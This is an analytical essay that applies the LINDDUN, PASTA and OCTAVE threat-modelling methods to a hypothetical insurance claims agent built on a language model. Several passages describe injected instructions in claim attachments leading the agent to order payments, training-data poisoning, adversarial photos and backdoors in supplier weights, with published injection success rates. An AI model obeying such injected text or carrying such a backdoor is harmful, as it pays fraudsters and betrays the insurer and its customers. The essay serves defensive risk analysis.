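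The full method, which uses the mapping table and the threat trees, is now called LINDDUN PRO. LINDDUN GO is a lighter version that replaces the trees, which had about 100 end points, with 35 cards. Langthaler, Eibl and colleagues describe a session in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LINDDUN GO for Privacy Threat Modeling*. A group that ideally includes developers, lawyers and security staff shuffles the deck and takes turns drawing cards. Each card names the parts of a system where a threat tends to arise and gives examples and questions for deciding whether it applies. The group discusses the card until nobody can think of another threat, then draws the next. The whole deck usually takes several hours. GO requires less expertise than PRO but is slightly less thorough.

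### Why proof can be a threat

STRIDE treats non-repudiation as a property to protect, while LINDDUN treats it as a threat, because proof of an action can help one party and harm another. A company that has paid a claim wants proof that the claimant received the money. A whistle-blower may need to be able to deny having sent a message, because proof of sending it would put them in danger.

Under LINDDUN, the log that the STRIDE analysis recommended for the claims assistant is another store of personal data because it keeps whatever the agent has read. Suppose a customer reports stolen jewellery, mentions in her letter that her son may have taken it, and withdraws the claim the next day. The log still has the letter, so she can't plausibly deny having written it. Liao and colleagues found a similar threat in a human resources chatbot. Its logs keep voice recordings, transcripts and session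 identifiers, which may prevent employees from denying that they asked about something sensitive.

The company can't fully satisfy both methods. Proof seems more important for a paid claim, since money has changed hands. A withdrawn claim leaves little to prove, so the company could delete the letter after a few weeks. Proof probably matters more in most systems. LINDDUN's creators wrote in 2014, as Langthaler and colleagues quote them, that the category applies only to "niche privacy applications" such as whistle-blowing and electronic voting.

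### Drawing the weights as personal data

The diagram of the claims assistant shows the model weights as a data store, so the mapping table assigns six questions to them. How seriously an analyst takes these questions depends on the store's label. An analyst who sees a file of numbers will answer that it contains no personal data and move on. If the store is labelled "past claimants' data, in a form nobody can look up", the analyst has to properly answer the six questions and the 12 about flows 9 and 10, which carry the weights in and out. LINDDUN leaves the choice of label to the analyst, and Langthaler and colleagues note that it comes with no instructions for drawing a suitable diagram.

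The label changes three of the four verdicts on the assistant's main privacy problems.

| Privacy problem | Category | Weights as a file of numbers | Weights as personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model memorises past claims | Data disclosure | Recordable | Prompted |
| Membership inference reveals who has claimed | Detecting | Recordable | Prompted, narrowly |
| The agent infers facts that nobody supplied | Linking | Prompted | Prompted |
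| Deleting a claim from the store leaves it in the model | Unawareness and unintervenability | Recordable | Prompted |

Language models can memorise parts of their training data and reproduce them later. If the agent writes a summary whenever it refers a case to the claims officer, a detail from one customer's burglary claim could appear in the summary of another customer's burst-pipe claim. The claimants would see very little of this. An analyst has to regard the weights as personal data, not only as numbers, to ask whether they contain more of it than the job requires. That question soon leads to memorised claims. Leaks from a system to its users were the most common kind in the literature that Liao and colleagues reviewed, appearing in 45% of the papers.

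Researchers disagree about whether LINDDUN covers membership inference, the attack that works out whether a given record was in the training data. Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026) state in *PriMod4AI* that it does not, while Liao and colleagues put the attack under LINDDUN's detecting category. The definitions favour Liao and colleagues. Detecting is defined as deducing a person's involvement by observation, which is close to a description of the attack. The 2018 wording is closer still, because in it an adversary can tell whether an item about somebody exists without being able to read it.

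Savaliya and colleagues have a point about practice, though. They compiled a separate list of model attacks from about 30 sources, then matched each attack to the nearest LINDDUN category. This shows that LINDDUN can at least record these attacks, but the researchers already knew about them. An analyst who had never heard of membership inference would have to ask whether anyone could tell that a person's claim is in the weights, and then realise that the agent's decisions might reveal it. A competent analyst would probably manage this, but could easily miss the threat.

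The inferred diabetes is easier to assess. Linking means connecting data items to learn more about someone, and the agent does this when it combines the claim on flow 2 with the customer's history on flow 3. Both are clearly personal data, so the verdict is *prompted* however the weights are labelled. But the inference may be wrong. If the insulin pump belonged to the customer's father, the closed claim contains false medical information about her, and flow 8 passes it on to the model. The original categories would be unlikely to lead an analyst to look for false personal data that the system has generated.

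Whether the analyst considers deleting personal data from the model depends on how the diagram labels the weights. The 2018 mapping table applies unawareness only to external entities, so the analyst considers that threat for the claimant and not for each data store. This includes asking whether she can have her data erased, which requires listing the places that hold it. The list includes the customer records and the closed claims, but it includes the weights only if the diagram labels them as personal data rather than numbers. The company has no simple way to delete her data from the weights, since, as Bellemans, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Right Tool for the Job*, nobody can in general selectively untrain a model on data it has absorbed.

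The diagram doesn't show which model the monthly job starts from. If it starts from last month's weights, a deleted claim can keep influencing the model indefinitely. If it starts each month from the original model and trains on all the remaining closed claims, a deletion takes effect at the next run. This takes more computing time, but the company can easily choose it now and would find it awkward to switch after a customer complains.

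### Poisoning, photos, injection and overpayment

LINDDUN does badly on the four test cases, but this is weak evidence against it, because all four end with the company paying money it shouldn't and none depends on what happens to anyone's personal data.

LINDDUN doesn't cover poisoning, because the fraudster's claims are his own and nobody learns anything about another customer. It also doesn't cover the altered photo, because the claimant supplies the photo himself and the harm is a wrong payment.

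The injected instruction also falls outside LINDDUN, but a similar attack would fall within it. If text in an attachment made the agent copy another customer's records into a letter, that would clearly be data disclosure. Liao and colleagues include such attacks in their version of LINDDUN for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. A team that had read about them might well think of the €480 payment too, but it would have to record that threat somewhere else.

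With no attacker, the result is again *outside*, but for a different reason than in STRIDE. LINDDUN's current definitions don't require an attacker, and a company that keeps too much data counts as a threat even if it means well. The result is *outside* because an agent that pays doubtful claims too readily isn't a privacy problem. If the agent instead refused claims from people it had wrongly inferred to be ill, the analyst would have much to record under linking.

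Another analyst could reasonably call the first three cases *recordable*, because the definition of non-compliance includes departures from good security practice. But the LINDDUN GO card on that subject includes advice to consider security threat modelling as a complementary method, so the non-compliance heading is weak evidence that LINDDUN itself covers the threat.

### What studies of the method found

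*Empirical evaluation of a privacy-focused threat modeling methodology* (Wuyts, Scandariato and Joosen, 2014) reports three studies of the original LINDDUN. The studies assessed correctness and completeness (roughly, precision and recall), productivity, ease of use and reliability. The analysts ranged from students to experienced practitioners. Wuyts's thesis describes one study during requirements analysis, another during architectural design, and a comparison with privacy experts, who also made a few mistakes.

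Wuyts and colleagues call the results encouraging overall. In Langthaler and colleagues' summary, correctness was satisfactory, completeness needed improvement, and participants rated drawing the diagram as moderately difficult. Low completeness was also the main weakness in the first STRIDE experiments. Wuyts lists low completeness, confusing threat trees and a confusing overlap with STRIDE among the method's shortcomings. Her remedies included fuller trees and using the mapping table as a checklist.

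The studies are useful evidence, but the people who ran them had helped create the method. LINDDUN's developers have also reworked its threat trees several times since, so the results apply to an older version, and current teams may do better or worse.

Langthaler and colleagues (2025) tried LINDDUN GO on an electric-car charging point in a local energy community, a group of neighbours who trade renewable electricity. The charging point needs a forecast of how much power the members will produce and use, which requires detailed smart-meter readings, sometimes taken every five seconds. The team drew one version of the system in which the community makes the forecast itself and another in which it sends the readings to an outside company. They expected the second version to be worse for privacy.

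Three analysts who had never used LINDDUN or STRIDE played through the cards. The same threats came up in both versions, but the analysts considered the linking and identifying threats a problem only where the readings went to the outside company. The method therefore exposed the flaw the researchers had planted. It also turned up threats the researchers hadn't expected, especially under unawareness, and they attributed this oversight to their own technical backgrounds. One proposed remedy was to add up the readings of several households before sending them out.

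They had trouble with two categories. They found non-compliance too general to be of much use, and they couldn't assess detecting at all because its cards cover error messages, status messages and other details that their design did not yet specify. The second problem is more worrying for an AI system because membership inference belongs under detecting. A team working from an early diagram of the claims assistant might well skip the category as unanswerable and never consider the model's decisions.

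Langthaler and colleagues regard the completeness of the analysis as one of LINDDUN GO's main advantages. Their case study only weakly supports this, because it covered one system and had no independent list of threats to check the results against. It does suggest that newcomers can use the cards productively but will need help with countermeasures, because deriving them took privacy knowledge that the cards don't provide.

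### LINDDUN for generative AI

Liao and colleagues, at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the technology company Huawei, have extended LINDDUN to generative AI. They reviewed about 60 papers on privacy attacks, and three researchers applied ordinary LINDDUN PRO to the HR chatbot, where they found 127 threats. Wherever the existing trees had no suitable place for a threat, they considered adding one. The result has nine new entries:

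- Two under data disclosure cover data structures inside a model that someone can reverse to recover personal data, and *fabrication*, meaning false personal data that the model invents.
- Five under unawareness and unintervenability cover the difficulty of seeing, correcting or erasing data that a model has absorbed or made up, and interference with people's decisions, for instance through manipulation.
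- Two under non-compliance cover the EU's AI Act and AI standards.

For the claims assistant, the new entries on erasure would lead the analyst to consider the deletion problem, regardless of how they had labelled the weights. The entry on fabrication would lead them to consider the false diagnosis.

The team then tried the extended version on a second system, a multi-agent assistant that can book travel, order food and write messages for its user. They found 98 threats and needed no further entries. Only nine of the 98 came under the new entries, even though the team had left out the parts of the system unrelated to generative AI.

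Liao and colleagues take the low share as support for building on an existing method, which seems right. But it doesn't show that analysts using ordinary LINDDUN would have found the other 89 threats, since a threat can fit an existing category that wouldn't have led anyone to it. The extension also contains 100 examples from AI systems, spread over nearly all the categories. These may help newcomers more than the nine entries do, though nobody has yet measured this. The extension's developers also did the analysis, with two industry practitioners reviewing the threats and no outside participants.

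Several of the same researchers argue in *The Right Tool for the Job* that LINDDUN is now weaker at providing remedies for threats than at finding them. Its published guidance links solutions to the seven broad categories and is older than the entries for AI. Many standard solutions also assume a record that someone can look up, correct or delete. If the HR chatbot invents a statement about an employee, no such record exists, and suppressing one answer doesn't stop the model from producing a similar one later.

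A company's options depend on how much of the system it controls. Bellemans and colleagues give the example of differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one record but is impossible for a company that only rents a model through another firm's interface. The insurer runs its own fine-tuning job, so it could protect its claimants this way, but not the people whose data went into the original model. Bellemans and colleagues propose that teams rule out solutions they lack the control to implement before ranking the rest. They wrote a position paper, and the detailed guide from threats to solutions that they call for does not exist yet.

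### Tools that use language models

Mollaeefar, Bissoli and Ranise (2024), in *PILLAR*, say that LINDDUN demands a lot of manual effort and leaves developers with a long list of threats and little idea where to begin. To reduce this work, their tool lets the user describe a system in ordinary language or upload a picture of the diagram. An LLM then draws the data-flow diagram, works through the LINDDUN GO cards or the flows that LINDDUN PRO would cover, and suggests solutions. For GO, the tool can also imitate a team, with several LLM agents with different expertise assessing each card and reading one another's answers over several rounds before another agent makes the final decision.

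Mollaeefar and colleagues say that discussion between agents improves accuracy, but they report no test of PILLAR on any system. Langthaler and colleagues concluded from their own session that a varied team is desirable because technical people overlook things. Several copies of one model with different instructions may have more in common than an engineer and a lawyer. PILLAR can draw its agents from different providers, which might make them more varied.

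Savaliya and colleagues' tool, PriMod4AI, works through a written version of the diagram one data flow at a time. For each flow, it retrieves the seven most relevant passages from two collections, one containing the LINDDUN trees and the other the attacks on models. An LLM then uses the passages to list threats, giving each a LINDDUN category and a source. The collection of attacks is the main advance on PILLAR, which Savaliya and colleagues say can't identify membership inference because it has only the traditional categories.

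They tested the tool with two openly available LLMs on two AI systems, one that stores data about faces and one that combines camera images with other sensor data. They report broad coverage of the LINDDUN categories, additional threats to the models themselves, and consistent results across the two LLMs. The consistency is weak evidence that the threats are real, because both LLMs used the same retrieved passages. Both could easily report a threat that the system doesn't have, or miss one that neither collection describes.

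## Can PASTA rank attacks on a model by their business impact?

PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, includes a way to rank attacks by business impact. The team begins by writing down what the business needs from the system and what failure would cost, and ends by estimating the cost of each attack that could cause such a failure. STRIDE and LINDDUN, by contrast, can leave a team with a long list of threats and little help in deciding which to deal with first. PASTA is a heavier process, which Shevchenko and colleagues call laborious, and it needs input from senior decision-makers and operations staff as well as developers.

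### The seven stages

Each stage uses what the earlier ones produced, and most also draw on outside material. The table combines the activities that Shevchenko and colleagues list with the outside sources recommended in VerSprite's *Understanding the 7 Stages of PASTA Threat Modeling*. VerSprite, the security firm that UcedaVélez heads, sells PASTA assessments.

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
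| 1. Define objectives | Business goals, legal duties, estimates of what disruption would cost | Objectives, with the cost of missing each |
| 2. Define technical scope | Asset inventories, architecture diagrams | A list of components and what they depend on |
| 3. Decompose the application | Use cases, design documents | A data-flow diagram with actors, assets, entry points and trust boundaries |
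| 4. Analyse threats | Threat intelligence, records of past security events | Plausible attack scenarios |
| 5. Analyse vulnerabilities and weaknesses | Catalogues of known flaws, abuse cases | The weaknesses that each attack could exploit |
| 6. Model attacks | Threats and weaknesses from stages 4 and 5 | Attack trees, ideally tested by trying the attacks |
| 7. Analyse risk and impact | Attacks that work, costs from stage 1 | Ranked risks, countermeasures and the risk that remains |

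Suppose that in stage 1 the insurer sets two objectives for the claims assistant. It wants to limit wrongful payments and to keep its promise to settle small claims within two days or pay the customer €50. Stage 2 lists the technology, such as the language model and the software that opens attachments. Stage 3 produces the data-flow diagram and marks the claimant's letters as an untrusted entry point.

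In stage 4 the team reads about attacks on similar systems and picks two, prompt injection and floods of junk claims. In stage 5 it finds a weakness for each. The agent can order a payment based on an attachment, and mail intake doesn't limit how many claims one sender can submit. In stage 6 the team draws an attack tree for each and tries both attacks on a copy of the system. In stage 7 it works out what the attacks would cost.

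Suppose junk floods would make 1,500 genuine claims late in a typical year, at a cost of €50 each, or €75,000 in total. If the company had left its two-day promise out of stage 1, the same floods would have cost nothing and ranked last, even though the system and the attack were unchanged. A team can therefore change the final ranking by changing its objectives, without learning anything new about its security, which is a good reason for the people who set the objectives to review the ranking too.

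### What does an injected e-mail cost?

The usual way to price a repeated attack is to multiply three numbers:

expected annual loss = attempts per year × success rate × loss per success

If the company receives 2,000 injected e-mails a year, 5% of them succeed and each success costs €480 (all invented figures), the expected annual loss is €48,000. That ranks injection below the junk floods. But if the success rate could be between 1% and 30%, the loss could be between €9,600 and €288,000. Injection overtakes the floods at a success rate of about 7.8%, so the company needs to know whether the rate against its agent is above or below that.

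The €500 limit caps the loss per success, and the company can estimate the number of attempts by searching a sample of its mail for hidden text, though it will probably miss some. It is harder to estimate the success rate, which depends on the model and its safeguards. VerSprite describes PASTA's attack trees as having probabilities on each branch, but the seven stages include no procedure for measuring such a probability on a language model.

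Others have measured how often attacks succeed, with very different results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it from its user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model.

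AI companies publish their own attack success rates. Anthropic's rate for one attempt on Claude Opus 5 is 0.2%, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average of 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. VentureBeat reports 7.03% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, falling to 2.09% with safeguards. The last column below shows what the insurer would lose if attacks on its agent succeeded at each of these rates.

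| Source | Model and setting | Success rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier on Security | Claude Opus 5, one attempt | 0.2% | €1,920 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Most resistant of 13 models | 0.5% | €4,800 |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.8, coding, with safeguards | 2.09% | €20,064 |
| TechRepublic | GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks | 3.77% | €36,192 |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.8, coding, without safeguards | 7.03% | €67,488 |
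| Dziemian and colleagues | Least resistant of 13 models | 8.5% | €81,600 |

These rates come from different attacks on different tasks, so the table can't be used to judge which model is safest. It does show that the insurer would learn little by borrowing one of them. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to a single-turn attack, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. A fraudster writing to an insurer would have to guess the conversation and the action.

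On the other hand, a fraudster can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed about 99% of the time. The reported 63% is much lower, so some targets are evidently much harder to attack than others. A fraudster who finds an attachment that works will also send it again, so a rate measured in January may be too low by June.

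The insurer could run its own tests in stage 6, but it would need many. If 5 of 100 test injections succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 2% to 11%, which is too wide to show whether injection ranks above the floods. If 50 of 1,000 succeed, the interval narrows to roughly 4% to 6.5%, and the floods rank higher. Even then, the result holds only for attacks like the ones in the test, and the monthly fine-tuning job may change it.

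A company that can't run that many tests can estimate a range for the rate instead of a single number. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts give a range for each uncertain number. It then uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random from those ranges many times, to produce a range for the total risk. If the insurer considers 1%, 5% and 30% equally likely, the average is 12% and the expected loss is €115,200. Injection now ranks above the floods, although the middle estimate is still 5%.

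### A weakness with no faulty line of code

Adversarial examples cause problems earlier in the process, because stages 4 and 5 rely on records of past attacks and flaws. For stage 4, VerSprite recommends MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real intruders have used. In stage 5, the team consults CVE, a list of known flaws in particular products, and usually CVSS, which scores each flaw's severity. VerSprite warns against ranking by severity alone, since fewer than 5% of CVE flaws are ever confirmed as exploited.

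This works well when the flaw is in a specific piece of code. If the software that opens photo attachments has a bug, the CVE entry lists the affected versions, the company checks which version it runs, and an update fixes the bug. A model that gives the wrong answer for an altered photo may have no such bug. Its code can run as intended while its learnt weights produce the error.

A more useful description is an error rate. Let f be the model, x a photo, y the correct judgement of the damage, δ the alteration and ε the largest alteration allowed. The model's error on altered inputs is then

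Pr [ there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + δ) ≠ y ]

or, in words, the share of photos for which some small enough alteration would make the model wrong. This share depends on how much alteration the analyst allows and on which photos customers send. It is also an ideal figure. A real test shows only how often one particular attacker found a suitable alteration, and a better attacker may find more.

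An analyst who applies stage 5 to the altered photo can therefore do everything the stage requires and still miss the problem. The analyst looks up the image software, finds two known flaws and has them fixed, but the model's error rate doesn't change. Even a catalogue entry for the general weakness wouldn't show how often the insurer's own model fails, and that rate could change after the next fine-tuning run.

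Stage 4 has a related gap because it uses past security events to judge which attacks are likely. A claim paid because of an adversarial photo looks like any other paid claim, so unless somebody compares the photo with the damage, the company won't know there was an attack to record.

### Filling the gap with an attack library

PASTA's defenders reasonably reply that a team does not have to use conventional catalogues. Stages 4 to 6 accept any attack library, including MITRE ATLAS, a counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. VerSprite's *AI Hacking Services* describes how the firm applies the seven stages to AI. The firm adds training infrastructure and model files to the scope in stage 2, and looks for adversarial examples, data poisoning and prompt injection in stage 4. In stage 6, its testers carry out the attacks to confirm which ones work.

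The page is marketing and reports no results, but the approach makes sense. A team that follows it would very likely consider all three attacks on the claims assistant. The knowledge of those attacks would come from the library, though, and PASTA would provide the step where the team applies it. Stage 7 would still need a likelihood for each attack, and it is easier to confirm that an attack can work than to find out how often it does.

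Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, propose a way to score that likelihood for attacks on machine learning. Someone who knows the system answers a questionnaire about it with one kind of attacker in mind, such as a customer. Software then scores each attack on a list in four steps:

1. *Feasibility.* Each attack needs certain conditions, such as the ability to alter training data. The answers give each condition a score from 0 to 1, and the software multiplies the scores. It then puts the products on a logarithmic scale and stretches them so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.
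2. *Success rate.* The software looks up how often the attack succeeded in published experiments on similar systems. If it finds no exact match, it widens the search and gives looser matches less weight.
3. *Impact.* The answers also rate how severe each consequence would be for this system, from 0 to 1.
4. *Risk.* The software combines all of these into a score out of 10.

An attack may be digital, such as editing a photo file, or physical, such as sticking a printed pattern on the damaged object before photographing it. If F is feasibility and SR the success rate, the likelihood L across both versions is

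L = 1 − (1 − F_digital × SR_digital) × (1 − F_physical × SR_physical)

and the risk score is

S = 10 × L × I

where I is the impact, with a maximum score of 10. Shapira and colleagues' printed formula for I multiplies together one minus each severity, which would make severe consequences lower the score. Their text says the opposite, so they presumably meant one minus that product.

In the altered-photo example, again with invented figures, the digital version has a feasibility of 0.6 and a success rate of 50%, so its likelihood is 0.3. The physical version has a feasibility of 0.4 and a success rate of 25%, so its likelihood is 0.1. Together they give L = 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37. Two consequences with severities of 0.5 and 0.2 give I = 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the risk score is 2.2.

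That number can help the insurer compare attacks on the model, but it isn't an amount of money or a yearly probability. The most feasible attack on the list gets a feasibility of 1 even if all of them are difficult. The insurer can't convert 2.2 into euros to compare it with the €75,000 for junk floods, as stage 7 requires.

Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract the success rates from academic papers, then checked 50 records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, so an analyst would probably find close matches for a photo classifier but rely more on looser ones for an agent that reads letters and orders payments.

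Shapira and colleagues tested the method on six working systems from different organisations. Developers and researchers who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire, and they consistently agreed with the five highest-ranked attacks. Three experts in adversarial machine learning reviewed the results together and gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because owners and experts both saw the ranking before they judged it, and a plausible list is easy to agree with. A stronger test would have the experts rank the attacks without seeing the scores, or compare the scores with later losses. The experts usefully suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring could detect an attacker who sends thousands.

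One of the six systems scores product reviews for an online shop. Its two highest risks were reviews written to fool the model, with risk scores of 5.984 and 5.593. Shapira and colleagues then recalculated the risk scores as if the owner had retrained the model on adversarial examples, using published attack success rates against models trained that way. The two scores fell to 1.795 and 1.678, and attacks that slow the model down moved to the top. Retraining made the attacks less likely to work but did not remove them from the list, as a software update would have done with a conventional flaw.

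### Attackers in papers and in companies

Another problem with published success rates is that researchers have often assumed attackers have more access than real ones would. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in companies and compared their answers with the assumptions in research papers. The survey ran from April to July 2023 and left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about today's agents.

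An attack that uses full access to the model to build adversarial examples would have been possible against 4.1% of the participants' systems, compared with 34.6% for an attack that doesn't require access to the model itself. In most papers, this second kind of attack needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants allowed a number in that range. Participants tended to allow no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

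The claims assistant allows very few queries, so a success rate from a paper that allowed 1,000 would overstate the danger of the altered photo. Success rates from most of the poisoning papers would also overstate the danger, because those papers assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data. If the insurer closes 5,000 claims a month, 10% means 500 marked claims, which somebody would surely notice. Some attacks need less than 3%, or fewer than 150 claims, and an organised group might manage that.

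Grosse and colleagues found that 71.6% of survey participants gave outsiders no access to their training data, but the insurer's claimants write much of its training data. The insurer is therefore more exposed in this respect than most of the companies surveyed, and an industry average would be misleading. A PASTA team should instead work out the attacker's access from its own diagram in stage 3.

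### Putting risk first

A study of a related method gives some experimental support to PASTA's central idea that a team should decide what matters before it looks for threats. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared STRIDE-per-element with an extended version, eSTRIDE, at two automotive companies. The STRIDE teams ranked their threats at the end. The eSTRIDE teams first decided which assets had high-priority security objectives, then followed those assets from source to destination and skipped threat categories that didn't affect the objectives.

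| Company | Method | Valid threats | Valid threats per hour | High-priority threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, experienced in security | STRIDE | 12 | 3.0 | 4 |
| A, experienced in security | eSTRIDE | 13 | 2.6 | 8 |
| B, new to threat analysis | STRIDE | 40 | 5.7 | 6 |
| B, new to threat analysis | eSTRIDE | 32 | 5.6 | 15 |

The teams were about equally productive, but those that put risk first found at least twice as many high-priority threats. They didn't find these threats any sooner, because they spent much of the first day preparing the diagram. At company B, however, the STRIDE team found two high-priority threats that the eSTRIDE team missed.

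Each company had only one team per method, with 15 participants in all, so differences between participants could explain some of the result. The study also did not test PASTA, so although it supports setting priorities early, as PASTA does in stage 1, it can't show whether the other six stages are worth the work. VerSprite acknowledges that it has no data comparing the results of a full PASTA analysis with those of a lighter one.

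The researchers also checked the priorities that the STRIDE teams gave their own threats. They agreed with 73% of the ratings at company A but only 32% at company B, where they lowered half of them. The newcomers ranked threats poorly, although they were good at finding them. If this is common, a company without security experts should be cautious about stage 7, the part of PASTA that most distinguishes it from STRIDE.

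### The four test cases

PASTA gets the same verdicts as STRIDE on all four cases, partly for different reasons.

PASTA can record a poisoning attack better than STRIDE can, because an attack tree can hold the whole sequence of steps, but somebody has to know those steps. Shevchenko and colleagues note that attack trees are useful only when the analyst understands the system and its security problems well, and that the technique offers no guidelines for assessing the attacks on the tree.

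The altered photo is also *recordable*. An insurer that wants to limit wrongful payments would soon think of doctored photos, but nothing in PASTA's stages leads from those to adversarial ones. An AI attack library would probably lead a team to both the photo and the poisoning, but that help would come from the library rather than from PASTA, and a team that used only ATT&CK and CVE wouldn't have it.

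The injected instruction is *prompted*. In stage 3 the team marks the claimant's attachments as untrusted input, and in stage 5 it writes abuse cases, which describe how somebody could misuse each function. The function here is "read the attachment and decide whether to pay". A competent analyst who asks how a dishonest claimant might misuse it should think of an attachment that contains instructions for the model.

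The case with no attacker falls just outside PASTA's scope. In stage 1, the company would write down that it wants to settle claims fast and keep wrongful payments low, and someone might notice that the two objectives conflict. The later stages would not address the problem, because they deal with threats, exploitable weaknesses and simulated attacks, and there is no attack to simulate when an agent pays claims too readily. *MATRA* (2026), a risk-modelling method for AI agents, covers failures without an attacker by giving them a separate likelihood, based on how often they happen unprovoked.

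The insurer could estimate that likelihood by having people recheck a sample of paid claims. If the agent makes 10,000 payments a year averaging €300, and 3% are unjustified for this reason alone, the insurer loses €90,000 a year. On these invented figures, the overpayments would cost more than the junk floods (€75,000) or the injected e-mails (€48,000), but PASTA's ranking would omit the overpayments.

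## What does OCTAVE show about the assets an AI system depends on?

The diagram of the claims assistant shows how a claim moves through the company, but not who built the original model or whose computers retrain it. OCTAVE (Operationally Critical Threat, Asset, and Vulnerability Evaluation) is better at finding such dependencies because it starts from the information that matters most to the organisation, not from a diagram. A team chooses that information, lists every place that holds it, and considers what could happen to it there. Like PASTA, OCTAVE ranks the risks by their effect on the business.

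### The original method and its successors

Shevchenko and colleagues date OCTAVE to 2003, but *Introducing OCTAVE Allegro* (Caralli, Stevens and colleagues, 2007) dates the first OCTAVE framework to September 1999. The Software Engineering Institute developed the method to help the US Department of Defense comply with HIPAA, the American law that protects health records. It intended the method for organisations with 300 or more employees.

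Alberts, Dorofee and colleagues (2003), in *Introduction to the OCTAVE Approach*, describe three phases:

1. *Build asset-based threat profiles.* A small analysis team from the business and IT departments gathers information from senior managers, the managers of operational areas, and ordinary staff. It finds out what information they depend on, what threatens it and how they protect it now. The team then picks three to five critical assets and lists the threats to each.
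2. *Identify infrastructure vulnerabilities.* The team selects key components of the systems behind those assets and runs tools that search them for technical weaknesses.
3. *Develop security strategy and plans.* The team rates the harm from each threat as high, medium or low, and plans how to reduce the worst risks and improve the organisation's security practices.

The organisation's own staff lead an OCTAVE assessment, which could help identify what an AI system depends on. For example, a claims officer might mention that an outside firm corrects some of the training examples, which the engineer who drew the system diagram may not know.

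The full method takes a few weeks, and its guide fills 18 volumes. OCTAVE-S, a shorter version for small organisations, has its own manual, the *OCTAVE-S Implementation Guide, Version 1.0* (Alberts, Dorofee and colleagues, 2005). Three to five people who know the whole business do all the work in a few days, without holding workshops. They review the computer systems briefly instead of running tools.

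OCTAVE Allegro, from 2007, drops the workshops and the tools altogether. One person can carry it out, though some teams have had as many as seven members. Caralli and colleagues offered it as an alternative to the older versions, not a replacement, and the institute has since added another version, OCTAVE FORTE. Allegro suits the claims assistant because a team can apply it to one asset at a time, using published worksheets. It has eight steps:

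1. Define low, medium and high harm in each *impact area*, such as money or reputation, and rank the areas by importance.
2. Write a profile of each critical information asset.
3. List the asset's *containers*, which are the places where anyone stores, moves or processes it.
4. Note the worries that come to mind first about each container.
5. Expand these into threat scenarios, each with an actor, a means, a motive and an outcome, and use questionnaires to find more.
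6. Write down what each scenario would do to the organisation.
7. Score each risk.
8. Decide whether to accept the risk, reduce it, put off the decision or transfer the risk to someone else.

### Profiles of the training set and the weights

The model weights and the closed claims used for training are obvious candidates for a profile. The profiles below assume three outside parties that the diagram left out: a contractor who corrects the labels on training examples, a firm that rents out the computers used for fine-tuning, and the supplier of the original model.

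| | Closed-claims training set | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Why it matters | Teaches the model how to decide claims | Determine how the agent decides every claim |
| Owner | Head of claims | Head of claims |
| Custodian | Database team | Machine-learning engineers |
| Confidentiality | Only claims staff and the contractor may read it | Only the engineers may copy them |
| Integrity | Must contain honest claims and sound decisions | Only the fine-tuning job may change them |
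| Availability | Needed once a month | Needed whenever claims arrive |
| Technical containers inside the company | Mail intake, claims agent, closed-claims database | Weights store, server that runs the agent |
| Technical containers outside | Contractor's labelling software, rented computers | Rented computers, supplier's servers |
| Physical containers | Printed claims on officers' desks | Backup drive in a cupboard |
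| Human containers | Claims officers, contractor's staff | Engineer who knows how to rebuild the current version |

Caralli and colleagues distinguish an asset's owner, who sets the requirements for protecting it, from its custodian, who looks after its containers. They found that business owners often leave everything to the IT department. Owners would be especially tempted to do this with model weights, which look purely technical. But an engineer can only confirm that the right program wrote the file, so someone who understands claims has to judge whether the model decides them well.

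The integrity row covers more than STRIDE's tampering category. In Allegro, integrity means that an asset stays in the condition and fit for the purposes its owner intended. The institute's worked example is a hospital's billing data, where the integrity requirement limits who may change a record and also limits staff to entering services the patient received. An insurer can write a similar requirement for its training data. Poisoned examples would then breach it, even if an authorised program made every change to the database.

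### What the containers add to the diagram

On the diagram, flow 8 goes directly from the closed claims to the fine-tuning job. If a contractor corrects the labels along the way, customers' claims leave the company and an outsider helps decide what the model learns. A careless or bribed labeller could change how the agent treats future claims without breaking into any of the insurer's systems. The contractor might also hand some of the work to another firm. Caralli and colleagues warn of the same problem with outsourced computing, where a service provider may pass data to other providers that its customer doesn't know about.

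The supplier of the original model also matters because the monthly job fine-tunes weights that somebody else trained. A backdoor planted in those weights before the insurer received them might survive the fine-tuning, and the insurer's controls on its own closed claims would not prevent that. The list of containers gives the team a reason to find out where the weights came from and how it could check them.

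OCTAVE also counts people as containers of information. If only one engineer knows which settings and data produced the current weights, and she leaves, the company may be unable to rebuild them after a fault. Caralli and colleagues give the example of an employee who knows how to make the company's product but has never written it down.

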